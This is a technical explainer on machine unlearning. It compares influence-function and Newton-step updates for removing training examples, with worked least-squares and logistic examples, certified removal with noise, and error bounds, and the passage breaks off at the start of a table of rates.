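# Removing a training example from a model with influence functions, Newton steps and the Fisher information matrix

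## The deletion problem and the two formulas that approximate retraining

Machine unlearning is the task of removing the effect of chosen training examples from a model after training. It may be needed when a person invokes a legal right to have personal data erased, or when a publisher objects to the use of a copyrighted text. Deleting the record from the database doesn't change the model, because its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, still depend on the record.

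The exact way to remove a training example is to retrain the model without it, but this takes about as much computation as the first training run. A developer who receives deletion requests every week cannot retrain that often. Researchers therefore try to estimate the parameters that retraining would have produced, using only the finished model and its data. Much of this work relies on two short formulas, the influence function and the single Newton step. Both come from the statistics of the 1970s and early 1980s, and they differ in one matrix.

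### Training, gradient and curvature

Write θ for the list of a model's d parameters. For each of n training examples, a loss ℓᵢ(θ) measures how badly the model does on example i. If the model predicts a number, half the squared error is a common choice. Training searches for the parameters that make the sum of the losses as small as possible:

L(θ) = ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)

We call the result θ̂. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its d first derivatives. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and it is zero at a minimum. The Hessian is the d × d matrix of second derivatives. It describes curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters change. Moving the parameters a small distance from θ̂ raises the loss more in directions of high curvature than in directions of low curvature, so the data constrain the parameters more tightly in the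 high-curvature directions.

A deletion request names k examples, the forget set. The remaining n − k examples are the retained set, and retraining means minimising the retained loss L_r, the sum of the losses on those examples. Let g be the summed gradient of the forget set at θ̂. The gradient of the full loss is zero at θ̂, so the gradient of L_r there is −g. Unless g is zero, θ̂ does not minimise L_r, and both formulas estimate the change in parameters needed to reach the minimum.

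### Turning the weight down

The influence function treats deletion as the end of a continuous process. Give the forget set a weight w, and let θ(w) be the minimiser of

L_r(θ) + w · L_f(θ)

where L_f is the summed loss of the forget set. At w = 1 this is ordinary training, so θ(1) = θ̂. At w = 0 the forget set has no say, so θ(0) is the retrained model.

At every w the gradient of the weighted loss vanishes at its own minimiser:

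∇L_r(θ(w)) + w · ∇L_f(θ(w)) = 0

Differentiate this equation with respect to w. The parameters depend on w, which brings in the Hessian by the chain rule, and w also appears as a factor in front of the second term, which leaves a bare gradient. At w = 1 the outcome is

H · (dθ/dw) + g = 0, and so dθ/dw = −H⁻¹g

with H the Hessian over all n examples. This derivative is exact, but it describes only an infinitesimal change of weight. The approximation enters with the next move, which follows the tangent line all the way from w = 1 to w = 0. The weight changes by −1, the two minus signs cancel, and the estimate of the retrained parameters is

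θ̂ + H⁻¹g

This is the influence-function update. Multiplying by H⁻¹ lengthens the step in directions of low curvature, where moving the parameters raises the loss only slightly, and shortens it where curvature is high.

### One Newton step on the retained loss

Newton's method minimises a function by replacing it with a quadratic that has the same value, gradient and Hessian at the current point, and then jumping to the bottom of that quadratic. Apply it to the retained loss, starting at θ̂. For a move δ,

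L_r(θ̂ + δ) ≈ L_r(θ̂) − gᵀδ + ½ δᵀH_r δ

where H_r is the Hessian over the retained examples and the linear term uses the fact that their gradient at θ̂ is −g. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives H_r δ = g. The Newton-step update is therefore

θ̂ + H_r⁻¹g

The two updates use the same gradient and differ only in the matrix. H includes the curvature of the removed examples, while H_r excludes it. The derivation in Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) shows where this difference arises. It adds a small weight ε to one example's loss and expands the condition for a minimum, which yields a step that inverts the Hessian of the reweighted loss. It then keeps only first-order terms, which removes the part of that Hessian multiplied by ε. Substituting the value of ε that corresponds to full removal before dropping that part gives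 the Newton step.

If the loss is exactly quadratic, the quadratic model equals the retained loss, so one Newton step reaches its minimum. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) points this out for ordinary least squares. The influence function is not guaranteed to reach the minimum even in that case.

### Three points and a line

A one-parameter model shows how large the gap can be. Fitting y = θx to the points (1,1), (1,2) and (2,8) by least squares, with half the squared error as the loss, gives a Hessian equal to the sum of the squared x values, 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. The products xy sum to 1 + 2 + 16 = 19, so θ̂ = 19/6, about 3.17.

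Now delete (2,8). Retraining on the other two points gives θ = 3/2. The correct change is thus −5/3.

At θ̂ the model predicts 19/3 for the deleted point, which leaves a residual of 5/3. The gradient of the point's loss is minus the residual times x, so g = −10/3. The retained Hessian is 1 + 1 = 2, and the Newton step gives 19/6 − (10/3)/2 = 1.5, the exact answer. The influence function uses the full Hessian, 6, and gives 19/6 − (10/3)/6, or about 2.61. This moves the parameter in the right direction but only one third of the needed distance.

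In the weighted problem, θ(w) = (3 + 16w)/(2 + 4w). The influence function goes wrong because it extrapolates from the slope at w = 1, which is only 5/9, while the slope rises to 5 at w = 0. Halving the weight of the point moves θ only from 3.17 to 2.75, a quarter of the change that full removal produces. A heavily weighted point continues to affect the fit strongly until most of its weight is gone.

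The other two points behave much better:

| Deleted point | Leverage | Retraining | Newton step | Influence function | Share of the change that the influence function predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1/6 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 3.53 | 5/6 |
| (1,2) | 1/6 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 3.36 | 5/6 |
| (2,8) | 2/3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 2.61 | 1/3 |

### Leverage

The share in the last column is one minus the leverage in the second. In least squares the leverage of example i is

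hᵢ = xᵢᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ

where xᵢ is the example's feature vector and X stacks the feature vectors of all examples. With one parameter this is the point's squared x divided by the sum of all the squared x values, so (2,8) has leverage 4/6. As Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, put it, leverage is the sensitivity of the fitted value to the example's own label. Raise the label 8 to 9 and the model's prediction at x = 2 rises by two thirds.

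That the correction is one simple factor follows from an identity for inverses, the Sherman-Morrison formula. In least squares a single example contributes the matrix xxᵀ to the Hessian, which has rank one: it carries curvature in one direction only. The formula gives the inverse after subtracting such a matrix from the inverse before:

(H − xxᵀ)⁻¹ = H⁻¹ + H⁻¹xxᵀH⁻¹ / (1 − h), with h = xᵀH⁻¹x

Multiply both sides by g. The gradient of a squared error is a multiple of x, so everything on the right collapses into multiples of H⁻¹g, and the sum is

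H_r⁻¹g = H⁻¹g / (1 − h)

For one deleted example, the Newton step is the influence-function step divided by one minus the leverage, so computing it doesn't require inverting a second matrix. The same holds for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into the probability of a yes-or-no label. Here an example's curvature is p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where p is the predicted probability, and its leverage is p(1 − p)xᵀH⁻¹x. When the model classifies an example with near certainty, p(1 − p) is close to zero and the example contributes almost no curvature.

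In a least-squares fit without a penalty, the leverages of all examples add up to d, so the average leverage is d/n. With a thousand examples per parameter, the two updates are nearly the same for a typical point. They differ more for unusual points, and for all points when the number of parameters is close to the number of examples.

Leverage also explains why a small residual is weak evidence that a point had little effect. A high-leverage point pulls the fitted line towards itself, which shrinks its residual. Dorseuil and colleagues use the classical identity that the residual under the full fit equals (1 − h) times the residual under the fit without the point. In the example, the model misses the label 8 by 5/3 before deletion. After deletion, it predicts 3 and misses by 5.

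They study privacy attacks, which try to tell from a model's loss on an example whether the example was in the training set, so they estimate the change in that loss rather than in the parameters. For each update, they estimate this change using the loss's tangent at θ̂. With the full squared error as the loss, retraining raises the deleted point's loss from 2.8 to 25, an increase of 22.2. Their influence-function estimate of the increase is 3.7, and their Newton-step estimate is 11.1. The Newton step gives exactly the right parameters in this example, but the estimate still misses half of the increase because the tangent ignores the loss's curvature. Anyone reporting a deletion's effect on a loss can avoid this second approximation by computing the loss at the updated parameters.

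### What the derivations take for granted

Both updates assume that training reached a minimum, which is why they can replace the retained gradient with −g. Suppose training of the three-point model stopped at θ = 3, slightly short of 19/6. The gradient of (2,8) is −4 there, and θ + H_r⁻¹g gives 3 − 4/2 = 1, which overshoots the correct 1.5. A Newton step with the actual gradient of the retained loss, which is 3, gives 3 − 3/2 = 1.5. Using −g takes less computation because it requires gradients only for the forget set, but any gradient left over from incomplete training becomes an error in the deletion update.

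The curvature matrix must also be invertible. In a least-squares model of house prices where exactly one house has a swimming pool, the pool coefficient serves only to fit that house, so the house has leverage 1 and the model reproduces its price exactly. If the house is deleted, the retained data do not determine the coefficient, and H_r has no inverse. The influence-function update still exists, but the house's residual is zero, so g is zero and the update leaves the parameters unchanged, with the deleted price still readable from them. Damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity to the matrix before inverting it, makes H_r⁻¹g computable but does not help here, because g is still zero. A penalty on large coefficients during training does help. It keeps the model from fitting the price exactly, so g is no longer zero, and a Newton step on the penalised loss then takes the pool coefficient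 to zero, as retraining would.

Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, also warns that the least-squares estimate without the point is essentially undefined when the remaining rows no longer span the parameter space.

Finally, the change has to be small, in a different sense for each update. The influence function requires the forget set's curvature to be small compared with the curvature of everything else, which for one example means low leverage. The Newton step instead requires the retained Hessian to stay roughly constant between θ̂ and the retrained solution. Least squares meets this condition exactly. Logistic regression meets it only partly, because moving the parameters changes the predicted probabilities and therefore the factor p(1 − p) that each retained example contributes to the Hessian.

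These approximations assume that the loss has informative second derivatives. Koh and Liang tested what happens when it doesn't, using a linear support vector machine that separates handwritten ones from sevens. Its hinge loss is zero for points that the model classifies with enough margin and rises linearly for the others, so the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. When they set the derivatives at the kink to zero, the influence function considerably overestimated the effects of removal. When they instead computed influence with a slightly smoothed version of the loss, at the same trained weights, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the effects of actual retraining. The quadratic approximation failed with the original loss because the second derivative gave no information about how close a point was to the kink, which smoothing supplied.

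### From the jackknife to Hessian-vector products

Statisticians first derived these formulas for other purposes. The jackknife estimates how uncertain a statistic is by leaving out each observation in turn, recomputing the statistic, and measuring the spread of the results. In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, Jaeckel (1972) observed that leaving out an observation is the same as giving it a weight of zero. Jaeckel proposed giving it "only slightly less weight" than the others and taking the limit. For a one-parameter estimate defined by an equation of the maximum-likelihood kind, the resulting derivative is, up to sign, the observation's gradient divided by the average curvature, which is the influence function with d = 1. Jaeckel noted that Frank Hampel had defined the same derivative in 1968 and called it the "influence curve". Hampel was studying robustness,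 or how badly a few wild observations can distort an estimate. Rubinstein and Hopkins trace precursors back to Richard von Mises's work in the 1940s.

Cook studied the effect of single data points rather than the uncertainty of the whole estimate. In least squares, the rank-one formula gives the exact fit without each point from quantities of the full fit, so computing all n single-point deletions takes little more computation than one regression. Cook's measure of influence combines the residual with the leverage, and one of the examples shows why it needs both. In data on United States employment from 1947 to 1962, the year 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error but hardly affected the fit. The most influential year was 1951, which had neither the largest residual nor the largest leverage.

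No exact shortcut exists outside least squares. According to Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Pregibon (1981) used a single Newton step instead in *Logistic regression diagnostics* and found it remarkably accurate for leaving out one observation. These diagnostics are still in everyday use, and SAS includes them as a built-in option, described on the manual page for *The LOGISTIC Procedure*. Breheny, in lecture notes on advanced regression, calls such one-step approximations "usually pretty good" but cautions that they can be quite far from the true value if one point has a very large influence. This is a problem for someone who handles deletion requests, because the points with the most influence are the ones whose traces matter most.

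The two updates are also used in cross-validation, which tests a model on each example after training on all the others and so requires n retrainings. In *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees* (2019), which compares the two, they differ only in the subtraction of one example's Hessian. This subtraction is generally why the Newton step requires more computation. According to *Approximate Cross-validation* (2020), the infinitesimal jackknife needs one Hessian inversion for all n examples, whereas the Newton version needs n. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) write that the Newton step is rarely used at large scale for the same reason, since every new forget set requires a new inverse.

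Most early work dealt with tiny data sets. Koh and Liang mention a 1980 study with 24 observations and 10 parameters. They made the influence function computable for models of the size used in machine learning. Forming H takes on the order of nd² operations and inverting it takes another d³, which is infeasible for a network with millions of parameters. But the update needs only the vector H⁻¹g, which can be computed without forming H explicitly.

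H⁻¹g can be computed using Hessian-vector products. For any vector v, the product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. Automatic differentiation, which training software already uses to compute gradients, can find Hv with about as much computation as one more gradient. H⁻¹g is the vector t that minimises ½tᵀHt − gᵀt, because the minimum is where Ht = g. The method of conjugate gradients finds this minimum using H only in Hessian-vector products. It needs at most d iterations in exact arithmetic, and in practice far fewer give a good approximation.

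Each round still passes over all n examples, so Koh and Liang also used a random version. It builds up the inverse from the series I + (I − H) + (I − H)² + …, with the loss scaled so that the series converges, and at each step replaces H with the Hessian of one randomly drawn example. They tested both versions on a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters, trained on 55,000 images to recognise handwritten digits. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in the test loss closely matched the actual changes. The random version was also accurate with ten runs of 5,000 draws each, which is fewer draws in total than there were training images. These results are good evidence for a convex model trained to its minimum, but neural networks need separate evidence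 because their loss has many minima and training often stops before reaching any of them.

Koh and Liang wanted to explain predictions, and for that purpose one solve with H serves every training example. For deletion, the developer needs the new parameters and so must solve a new system for each g. Computing H_r v takes no more work than computing Hv, since it only skips the forget set. For a single request, the Newton step therefore takes no more computation than the influence function, which removes most of the old argument for using H, the wrong Hessian for deletion.

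Even so, each deletion request requires many passes over the training data. Storing the Hessian would avoid these passes, but this is infeasible when d is large. With a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries. Methods for large models therefore replace it with a matrix that is easier to compute, usually some form of the Fisher information matrix, which requires only first derivatives.

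## Certified removal from a linear classifier with one Newton step

Except in least squares, a Newton step usually gets close to the retrained parameters but doesn't reach them, and the remaining gap depends on the deleted example. Someone who inspects the updated model might therefore be able to use the gap to learn about that example. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) combined the Newton step with random noise for linear classifiers and proved a limit on how much such a person can learn.

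### Why closeness is not enough

Guo and colleagues use a small regression to show that a removal can fail even if the updated parameters are close to the retrained ones. Example i has a feature vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and its label is the number i. Each weight then depends on a single example. With a penalty on large weights, weight i is non-zero if example i was in the training data and zero if it was not. An update that leaves the weight small but non-zero therefore reveals that the example was in the training data.

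It can even reveal the deleted example's label. Suppose the loss is half the squared error and the penalty on each weight is 9/2 times its square. Training sets the fifth weight to 0.5, and retraining without the fifth example would set it to zero. The influence-function update gives 0.05, and anyone who knows the penalty can multiply this by 100 to recover the deleted label, 5. The Newton step gives exactly zero because the loss is quadratic, but with other losses it also leaves a remainder.

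### What certified removal means

Guo and colleagues therefore compare probabilities instead of distances. Their training algorithm A uses random numbers, so two runs on the same data give different models. A removal mechanism M takes the trained model, the dataset D and the example x, and returns an updated model. It performs (ε, δ)-certified removal if, for every dataset D, every example x in it and every set T of possible models,

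P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε · P(A(D without x) ∈ T) + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The first probability belongs to a model that learned from x and then had it removed, the second to a model that never saw x.

When δ is zero, the ratio between the two probabilities is at most e^ε, which is 1.105 at ε = 0.1 and 2.72 at ε = 1. At ε = 1, an observer who starts out thinking both histories equally likely can never become more than 73% sure of either. δ is roughly the probability that this limit fails, and the paper's experiments use δ = 0.0001.

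The definition is adapted from differential privacy, an older guarantee that applies to training itself. Differential privacy requires A(D) and A(D′) to be hard to tell apart whenever the two datasets differ in one example. A model trained this way depends little on any single example, so the removal mechanism can leave it unchanged. A model can also allow certified removal without being differentially private. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by looking up the most similar training example, is not private because it stores the training data itself, but deleting one record from it removes that example completely, with ε = 0.

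Private training usually makes a model much less accurate, even if nobody ever asks for a deletion. Guo and colleagues present certified removal as a compromise between private training and full retraining.

### The gradient that one step leaves behind

Their classifier minimises a convex loss ℓ that depends on the weighted sum θᵀx and the label, plus a penalty (λn/2)‖θ‖². Each of the n examples carries an equal share of the penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², which disappears along with the example. The gradient to remove is thus g = λθ̂ plus the gradient of ℓ on the deleted example, and the update is

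θ̂ + H_r⁻¹g

Guo and colleagues call the added term the influence function and cite Koh and Liang for it, but their update is a Newton step because they invert H_r. The name doesn't reliably indicate which matrix a method inverts, so readers comparing papers need to check.

Measuring how far the updated parameters are from the retrained ones requires retraining. The gradient of the loss on the retained data, evaluated at the updated parameters, is much easier to compute. Guo and colleagues call it the gradient residual, and for a strictly convex loss it is zero only at the retrained solution.

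Write s for the step H_r⁻¹g. The retained gradient is −g at θ̂, and along the step it changes by H̄s, where H̄ is the average retained Hessian on the line from the old parameters to the new ones. Since H_r s = g, the residual is

−g + H̄s = (H̄ − H_r)s

The paper uses the Hessian at one intermediate point instead of the average, which is not exact for vectors but leads to the same bound. If the curvature is constant, H̄ equals H_r and the residual is zero. This holds for least squares, where the step gives certified removal with ε = 0 and no noise.

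For other losses the bound rests on three assumptions:

- Every feature vector has length at most 1.
- The gradient of ℓ on any one example has length at most C.
- The second derivative of ℓ changes by at most γ when θᵀx changes by 1.

A step of length ‖s‖ then changes each retained example's Hessian by at most γ‖s‖. There are n − 1 of them, so

‖residual‖ ≤ γ(n−1)‖s‖²

The penalty makes the curvature at least λ(n−1) in every direction, which limits the step to ‖g‖/(λ(n−1)). The length of g is at most 2C. The deleted example's loss contributes up to C, and its share of the penalty up to another C, because at the minimum λθ̂ balances the average loss gradient. Substituting both limits gives the theorem:

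‖residual‖ ≤ 4γC² / (λ²(n−1))

Dividing once more by the minimum curvature λ(n−1) bounds the distance to the retrained parameters, so this distance shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². Rubinstein and Hopkins prove, under their own assumptions, a tight rate that includes the dependence on the number of parameters.

For logistic regression, C = 1 and γ = 1/4 satisfy the assumptions, and the bound becomes 1/(λ²(n−1)). With 10,001 examples and λ = 0.001, the bound is 100, which is useless because g had length at most 2 before the update. With λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.01, but such a strong penalty may make the classifier inaccurate.

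Guo and colleagues therefore derive a second bound, which uses the actual step:

‖residual‖ ≤ γ · ‖X_r‖ · ‖s‖ · ‖X_r s‖

X_r is the matrix of retained feature vectors, and ‖X_r‖ is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. A developer can compute all of these quantities at removal time.

### Eight yes and two no

A logistic model with no features and a single parameter θ shows how the residual behaves. It gives every case the same probability of "yes", p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Training on eight "yes" and two "no" outcomes gives p = 0.8 and θ̂ = ln 4 = 1.386.

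The loss gradient at θ̂ is 0.8 for each "no" and −0.2 for each "yes". Every outcome contributes the same curvature, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so H = 1.6 and H_r = 1.44. Deleting a "no" gives a Newton step of 0.8/1.44 and an influence-function step of 0.8/1.6.

| Deleted outcome | Retraining | Newton step | Influence function | Size of retained gradient before | Size after the Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
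| one "no" | 2.079 | 1.942 | 1.886 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| one "yes" | 1.253 | 1.247 | 1.261 | 0.2 | 0.008 |

Both updates work well for the "yes". For the "no", the Newton step covers 80% of the required change and the influence function 72%. The model had given the "no" a probability of only 0.2, so its gradient is large, and the step is long enough to reach a region where the curvature differs noticeably. The step for the "no" is four times as long as the step for the "yes", and its residual is about fifteen times as large, close to the factor of sixteen expected from the squared step length in the bound.

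The example has no regularisation (λ = 0), which makes the theorem's bound infinite, so the numbers illustrate the residual but not the theorem. The intermediate bound γ(n−1)‖s‖² does not depend on λ. For the "no" it is 0.69, about five times the true residual.

Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in images, where unusual examples were harder to remove. They trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 8s in MNIST, a standard collection of digits, and sorted the training images by the length of the step needed to remove them. The ten images with the longest steps were oddly shaped, and the ten with the shortest were typical 3s and 8s.

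Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, measured this for a different method, which continues training on the retained data with noisy gradient steps. They removed patches of indoor photographs from a model that estimates depth. Among five patches chosen to range from easy to hard, the noise needed for the same guarantee varied by a factor of about ten. Across all 38,400 patches, noise fitted to the individual patch was smaller than a single level that covers every patch, by a median factor of 11.

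### Hiding the residual in noise

A small residual alone does not certify removal, because its direction may still carry information about the deleted example. To hide this information, Guo and colleagues add a term bᵀθ to the loss when they first train the model, where b is a random vector with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. This technique, called loss perturbation, comes from earlier work on differential privacy.

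To see why it works, suppose that after a removal the gradient of the perturbed retained loss is u instead of zero. Then the gradient of

L_r(θ) + (b − u)ᵀθ

is exactly zero at the same parameters. The updated model is therefore the very model that retraining would have produced if the random draw had been b − u instead of b. An observer who knows all the retained data can work out the vector b − u, but cannot tell whether it was drawn at random or is a draw shifted by a residual. If σ is large compared with u, the two explanations are almost equally likely.

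For normally distributed noise, the guarantee holds as long as

‖u‖ ≤ σε/c, with c = √(2 ln(1.5/δ))

With δ = 0.0001, c is about 4.4, so at ε = 1 the noise must have a standard deviation σ of at least 4.4 times the residual. In the yes/no example, the residual of 0.13 requires σ = 0.57. A draw of b = 0.57 would move the trained parameter from 1.39 to 1.06, and a draw of −0.57 would move it to 1.79. Either shift is about half the change from deleting a "no". With 10,000 outcomes in the same proportions, the same draw would move the parameter by less than 0.001.

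The removal budget is σε/c. After each removal request, the algorithm computes the data-dependent bound on the new residual and adds it to a running total. If the total would exceed the budget, the algorithm retrains from scratch on the remaining data with a fresh random vector. Removing an oddly shaped digit adds more to the total than removing a typical one.

The residuals add up because each update corrects only for the newly deleted examples and leaves the earlier residuals in place. A further Newton step that uses the full gradient of the perturbed retained loss would reduce them. *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that, close enough to the solution, every extra step roughly squares the error. In the yes/no example, a second step after deleting a "no" moves the parameter from 1.942 to 2.073, which cuts the error from 0.138 to 0.007. Each extra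 step requires another gradient and another linear solve over the retained data.

### What the tests found

Guo and colleagues tested removal on four datasets. On MNIST, the linear classifier was the whole model. For LSUN (scene photographs) and SST (film reviews), they trained a linear classifier on features from a large network pretrained on public data. For SVHN (photographs of house numbers), they trained the feature network themselves with differential privacy.

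| Dataset | Classifier | Time to remove | Time to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | linear, on the images | 0.04 s | 15.6 s |
| LSUN | linear, on public features | 0.48 s | 124 s |
| SST | linear, on public features | 0.07 s | 61.5 s |
| SVHN | linear, on private features | 0.27 s | 1.5 h |

Removal was about 250 to 20,000 times as fast as training. The largest ratio compares updating only the last layer with retraining the whole network, because the private feature network needs no update.

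Raising λ or σ allows more removals before retraining but makes the classifier less accurate. On LSUN, with a million images and ε = 1, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 83.3% for a model that supports over 10,000 removals. Retraining took two minutes, and one run could handle 10,000 requests together. Using the Newton step therefore justifies losing five points of accuracy only if each request needs an immediate response, or if training takes far longer than it did here.

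Certified removal has a clearer advantage on SVHN. A network trained entirely with differential privacy, strict enough to cover ten removals, reached 22.7% accuracy at ε near 0.1. A private feature network with a removable linear layer on top also supported ten removals and reached 71.2%. Guo and colleagues explain that the last layer needs much less noise and can partly correct for the noisy features beneath it.

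On MNIST, the theorem's worst-case bound was several orders of magnitude above the data-dependent bound, so an algorithm that relied on the worst-case bound would retrain far too often. The data-dependent bound was still well above the true residual, so using it also leads to some unnecessary retraining.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, later ran the published MNIST code with three random seeds, and it triggered retraining after 232, 251 and 277 removals. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so they also computed the running total with rounding errors included, which brought retraining forward by at most four requests. When they instead bounded the final model's gradient directly, they found that the code had sometimes triggered retraining earlier than necessary.

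Incomplete training does much more harm than rounding. Benarroch and colleagues applied the Newton method to their depth model, a penalized least-squares regression with 1,537 parameters. After 1,000 steps of gradient descent, the guarantee was ε ≈ 4,000, which is no protection, and it became competitive only after 5,000 steps or more. Because the loss is quadratic, the unfinished training caused the whole residual. A developer can avoid the problem by solving a regression of this size directly, but that isn't an option for larger models, which developers rarely train to an exact minimum.

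### Noise after the step, and corrections instead of deletions

The method of Guo and colleagues must add noise during training, which makes the model less accurate even if no one ever requests a deletion. Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, avoid this by adding the noise after the Newton step. Their training algorithm minimizes the ordinary loss and stores the Hessian at the minimum. To delete k examples, the unlearning algorithm subtracts their contribution from the stored Hessian, takes one Newton step and adds Gaussian noise to the parameters. The unlearning algorithm needs the deleted examples but none of the retained ones.

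Moving the noise from training to deletion requires a different definition of removal. Guo and colleagues compare the updated model with the output of training alone, which is only possible if training is random. Sekhari and colleagues compare two runs of the whole pipeline. One trains on all the data and then deletes k examples, and the other trains without those examples and then processes an empty deletion request. Both runs add noise at the deletion stage, so training can be deterministic. The updated model is therefore compared with a retrained model that has noise added, which is less accurate than one without noise.

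Their noise is proportional to the worst-case error of the step, which is of order k²/n². They use this to calculate how many examples can be removed before the model's loss on new data rises by more than a fixed small amount. Independent noise in d coordinates has a total length proportional to √d, so the increase in loss stays small as long as √d · k²/n² is small, which allows k up to about n/d^(1/4). Differential privacy without a removal step needs noise of order k/n, and the same reasoning allows only n/d^(1/2). With 10,000 parameters, the Newton step allows the removal of a tenth of the data and differential privacy a hundredth, apart from constants that may be large. The Newton step allows more removals because it uses the specific examples to be removed. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, later established the exact limit for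 the differentially private methods.

Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, start from a different kind of request. A leaked address may appear in thousands of posts, and deleting all of them would throw away much harmless text. They correct the affected parts of the examples instead. If g is the summed gradient of the affected examples as they were, and g′ the summed gradient after correction, the update is

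θ̂ + H⁻¹(g − g′)

If examples are removed without corrected versions replacing them, g′ is zero and this is the influence-function update. It uses the Hessian of the original data, whereas a Newton step would use the Hessian of the corrected data. When only labels are corrected in logistic regression, the two Hessians are equal, because an example's curvature p(1 − p)xxᵀ does not depend on its label. Changing one "no" to "yes" in the example above gives 1.386 + 1/1.6 = 2.011 by either formula, while retraining gives 2.197. Correcting a feature does change the curvature, so the two updates differ.

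For strongly convex losses, Warnecke and colleagues certify the update with the same random linear term. In tests on four logistic regressions at ε = 0.1, the updated models' accuracy stayed close to that of retrained models for up to 60 changed features. Beyond that, accuracy dropped sharply for the spam and malware classifiers, which have thousands of features, because removing whole features required a lot of noise.

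Warnecke and colleagues also applied the update to neural networks, where they had no proof and relied on measurements. They trained a text model with 3.3 million parameters on *Alice in Wonderland* with a telephone number inserted. After the update, the model no longer ranked the number above other digit strings of the same length, whereas ordinary further training on the corrected text often left it recoverable. This is good evidence that the number had become hard to extract, though they tried three replacement texts for each number and reported the best. The evidence is much weaker than certified removal, which covers every possible test on the parameters. In an image classifier trained with 10,000 deliberately wrong labels, the update did not restore the original accuracy.

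### Convexity and the feature network

All three certificates depend on a convex loss. Convexity and a penalty give the retained loss a single minimum and a known lower bound on its curvature. Without these, a small gradient is little evidence that the model is close to a retrained one. A neural network's loss has neither property. The constants in the proofs also get worse when a model has about as many parameters as examples. For that case, Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, certify one noisy Newton step under a different definition.

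Guo and colleagues can therefore use a deep network only as a feature extractor for the linear classifier. If the extractor is fixed and its training data are public, the certificate covers only the examples used to train the linear layer. The LSUN extractor was trained on a billion Instagram images, and the method cannot remove the influence of any of them. If the extractor was trained on private data, it must be differentially private, and its ε and δ add to those of the removal step.

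Certifying removal from a whole network requires a different method. Mu and Klabjan's *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) covers non-convex losses without a Newton step. Their algorithm returns to an earlier checkpoint, which depends less on the deleted data, then resumes training on the retained set and adds noise.

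## How the error grows with the number of parameters and of removed examples

Guo and colleagues proved that the distance between the Newton step and the retrained parameters is at most 4γC²/(λ³(n−1)²). This bound shrinks as the dataset grows, but the penalty strength λ is usually tiny, and dividing by its cube can cancel the benefit. The bound covers only a single deletion and does not show how the error changes with the number of parameters. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) worked out how the error in logistic regression depends on the number of parameters and the number of removed examples, and how much more accurate the Newton step is than the influence function.

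### Where the cube comes from

Older proofs, such as the one by Guo and colleagues, divide by the minimum curvature three times: twice in bounding the squared length of the step, and once in turning the remaining gradient into a distance. They usually take this minimum over all possible parameters, since the retrained solution isn't known in advance.

Logistic regression without a penalty has no such positive minimum, because the factor p(1 − p) in each example's curvature shrinks exponentially as the parameters grow. A penalty guarantees a curvature of at least λn, but penalties that give good predictions are weak, with λ of order d/n. Rubinstein and Hopkins find that the older bounds are then of order k²n/d², which grows with n. For one deletion from a million examples with 100 parameters, this gives 100, whereas deleting an example typically moves the parameters by about 0.00001. The looseness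 matters in practice because Sekhari and colleagues set their noise by a bound of this kind, so their noise also grows as 1/λ³.

### Conditions near the Newton step

Rubinstein and Hopkins need a minimum curvature only in a ball around the Newton estimate. Let r be the radius of the ball, c the smallest curvature of the retained loss inside it, and u an upper bound on the length of the gradient of the retained loss at the Newton estimate. If u/c is less than r, the retrained parameters lie inside the ball, at most u/c from the Newton estimate.

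This follows from the slope of the loss along the straight line from the retrained parameters to the Newton estimate. The slope starts at zero, because the retained gradient is zero at the retrained parameters. It never falls along the line, because the loss is convex, and inside the ball it rises at a rate of at least c. If the retrained parameters were outside the ball, the line would run for a distance r inside it, and the slope at the Newton estimate would be at least cr. That is more than u, which contradicts the definition of u. The retrained parameters are therefore inside the ball, and the same argument shows that they are at most u/c from the Newton estimate.

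The model with eight "yes" and two "no" outcomes has no penalty, so the older bound is infinite. A finite bound can be computed without retraining. After a "no" is deleted, the Newton estimate is 1.942, where the gradient of the loss on the retained examples has size 0.129. The curvature of that loss is at least 0.88 within 0.15 of the estimate. Since 0.129/0.88 = 0.147 is less than 0.15, the retrained parameter must lie within 0.147 of the estimate. The true distance is 0.138.

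In the general theorem, u comes from the change in the retained Hessian along the step. Earlier proofs bound this change in every direction, while Rubinstein and Hopkins bound only its effect on the step itself. This makes a large difference when there are many parameters.

### The rates for logistic regression

To get explicit rates, they assume that the features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and that the best parameter vector has a length that does not grow with d. Both k and d must be much smaller than √n. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the rates are:

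| | Random forget set | Worst forget set of size k |
|---|---|---|
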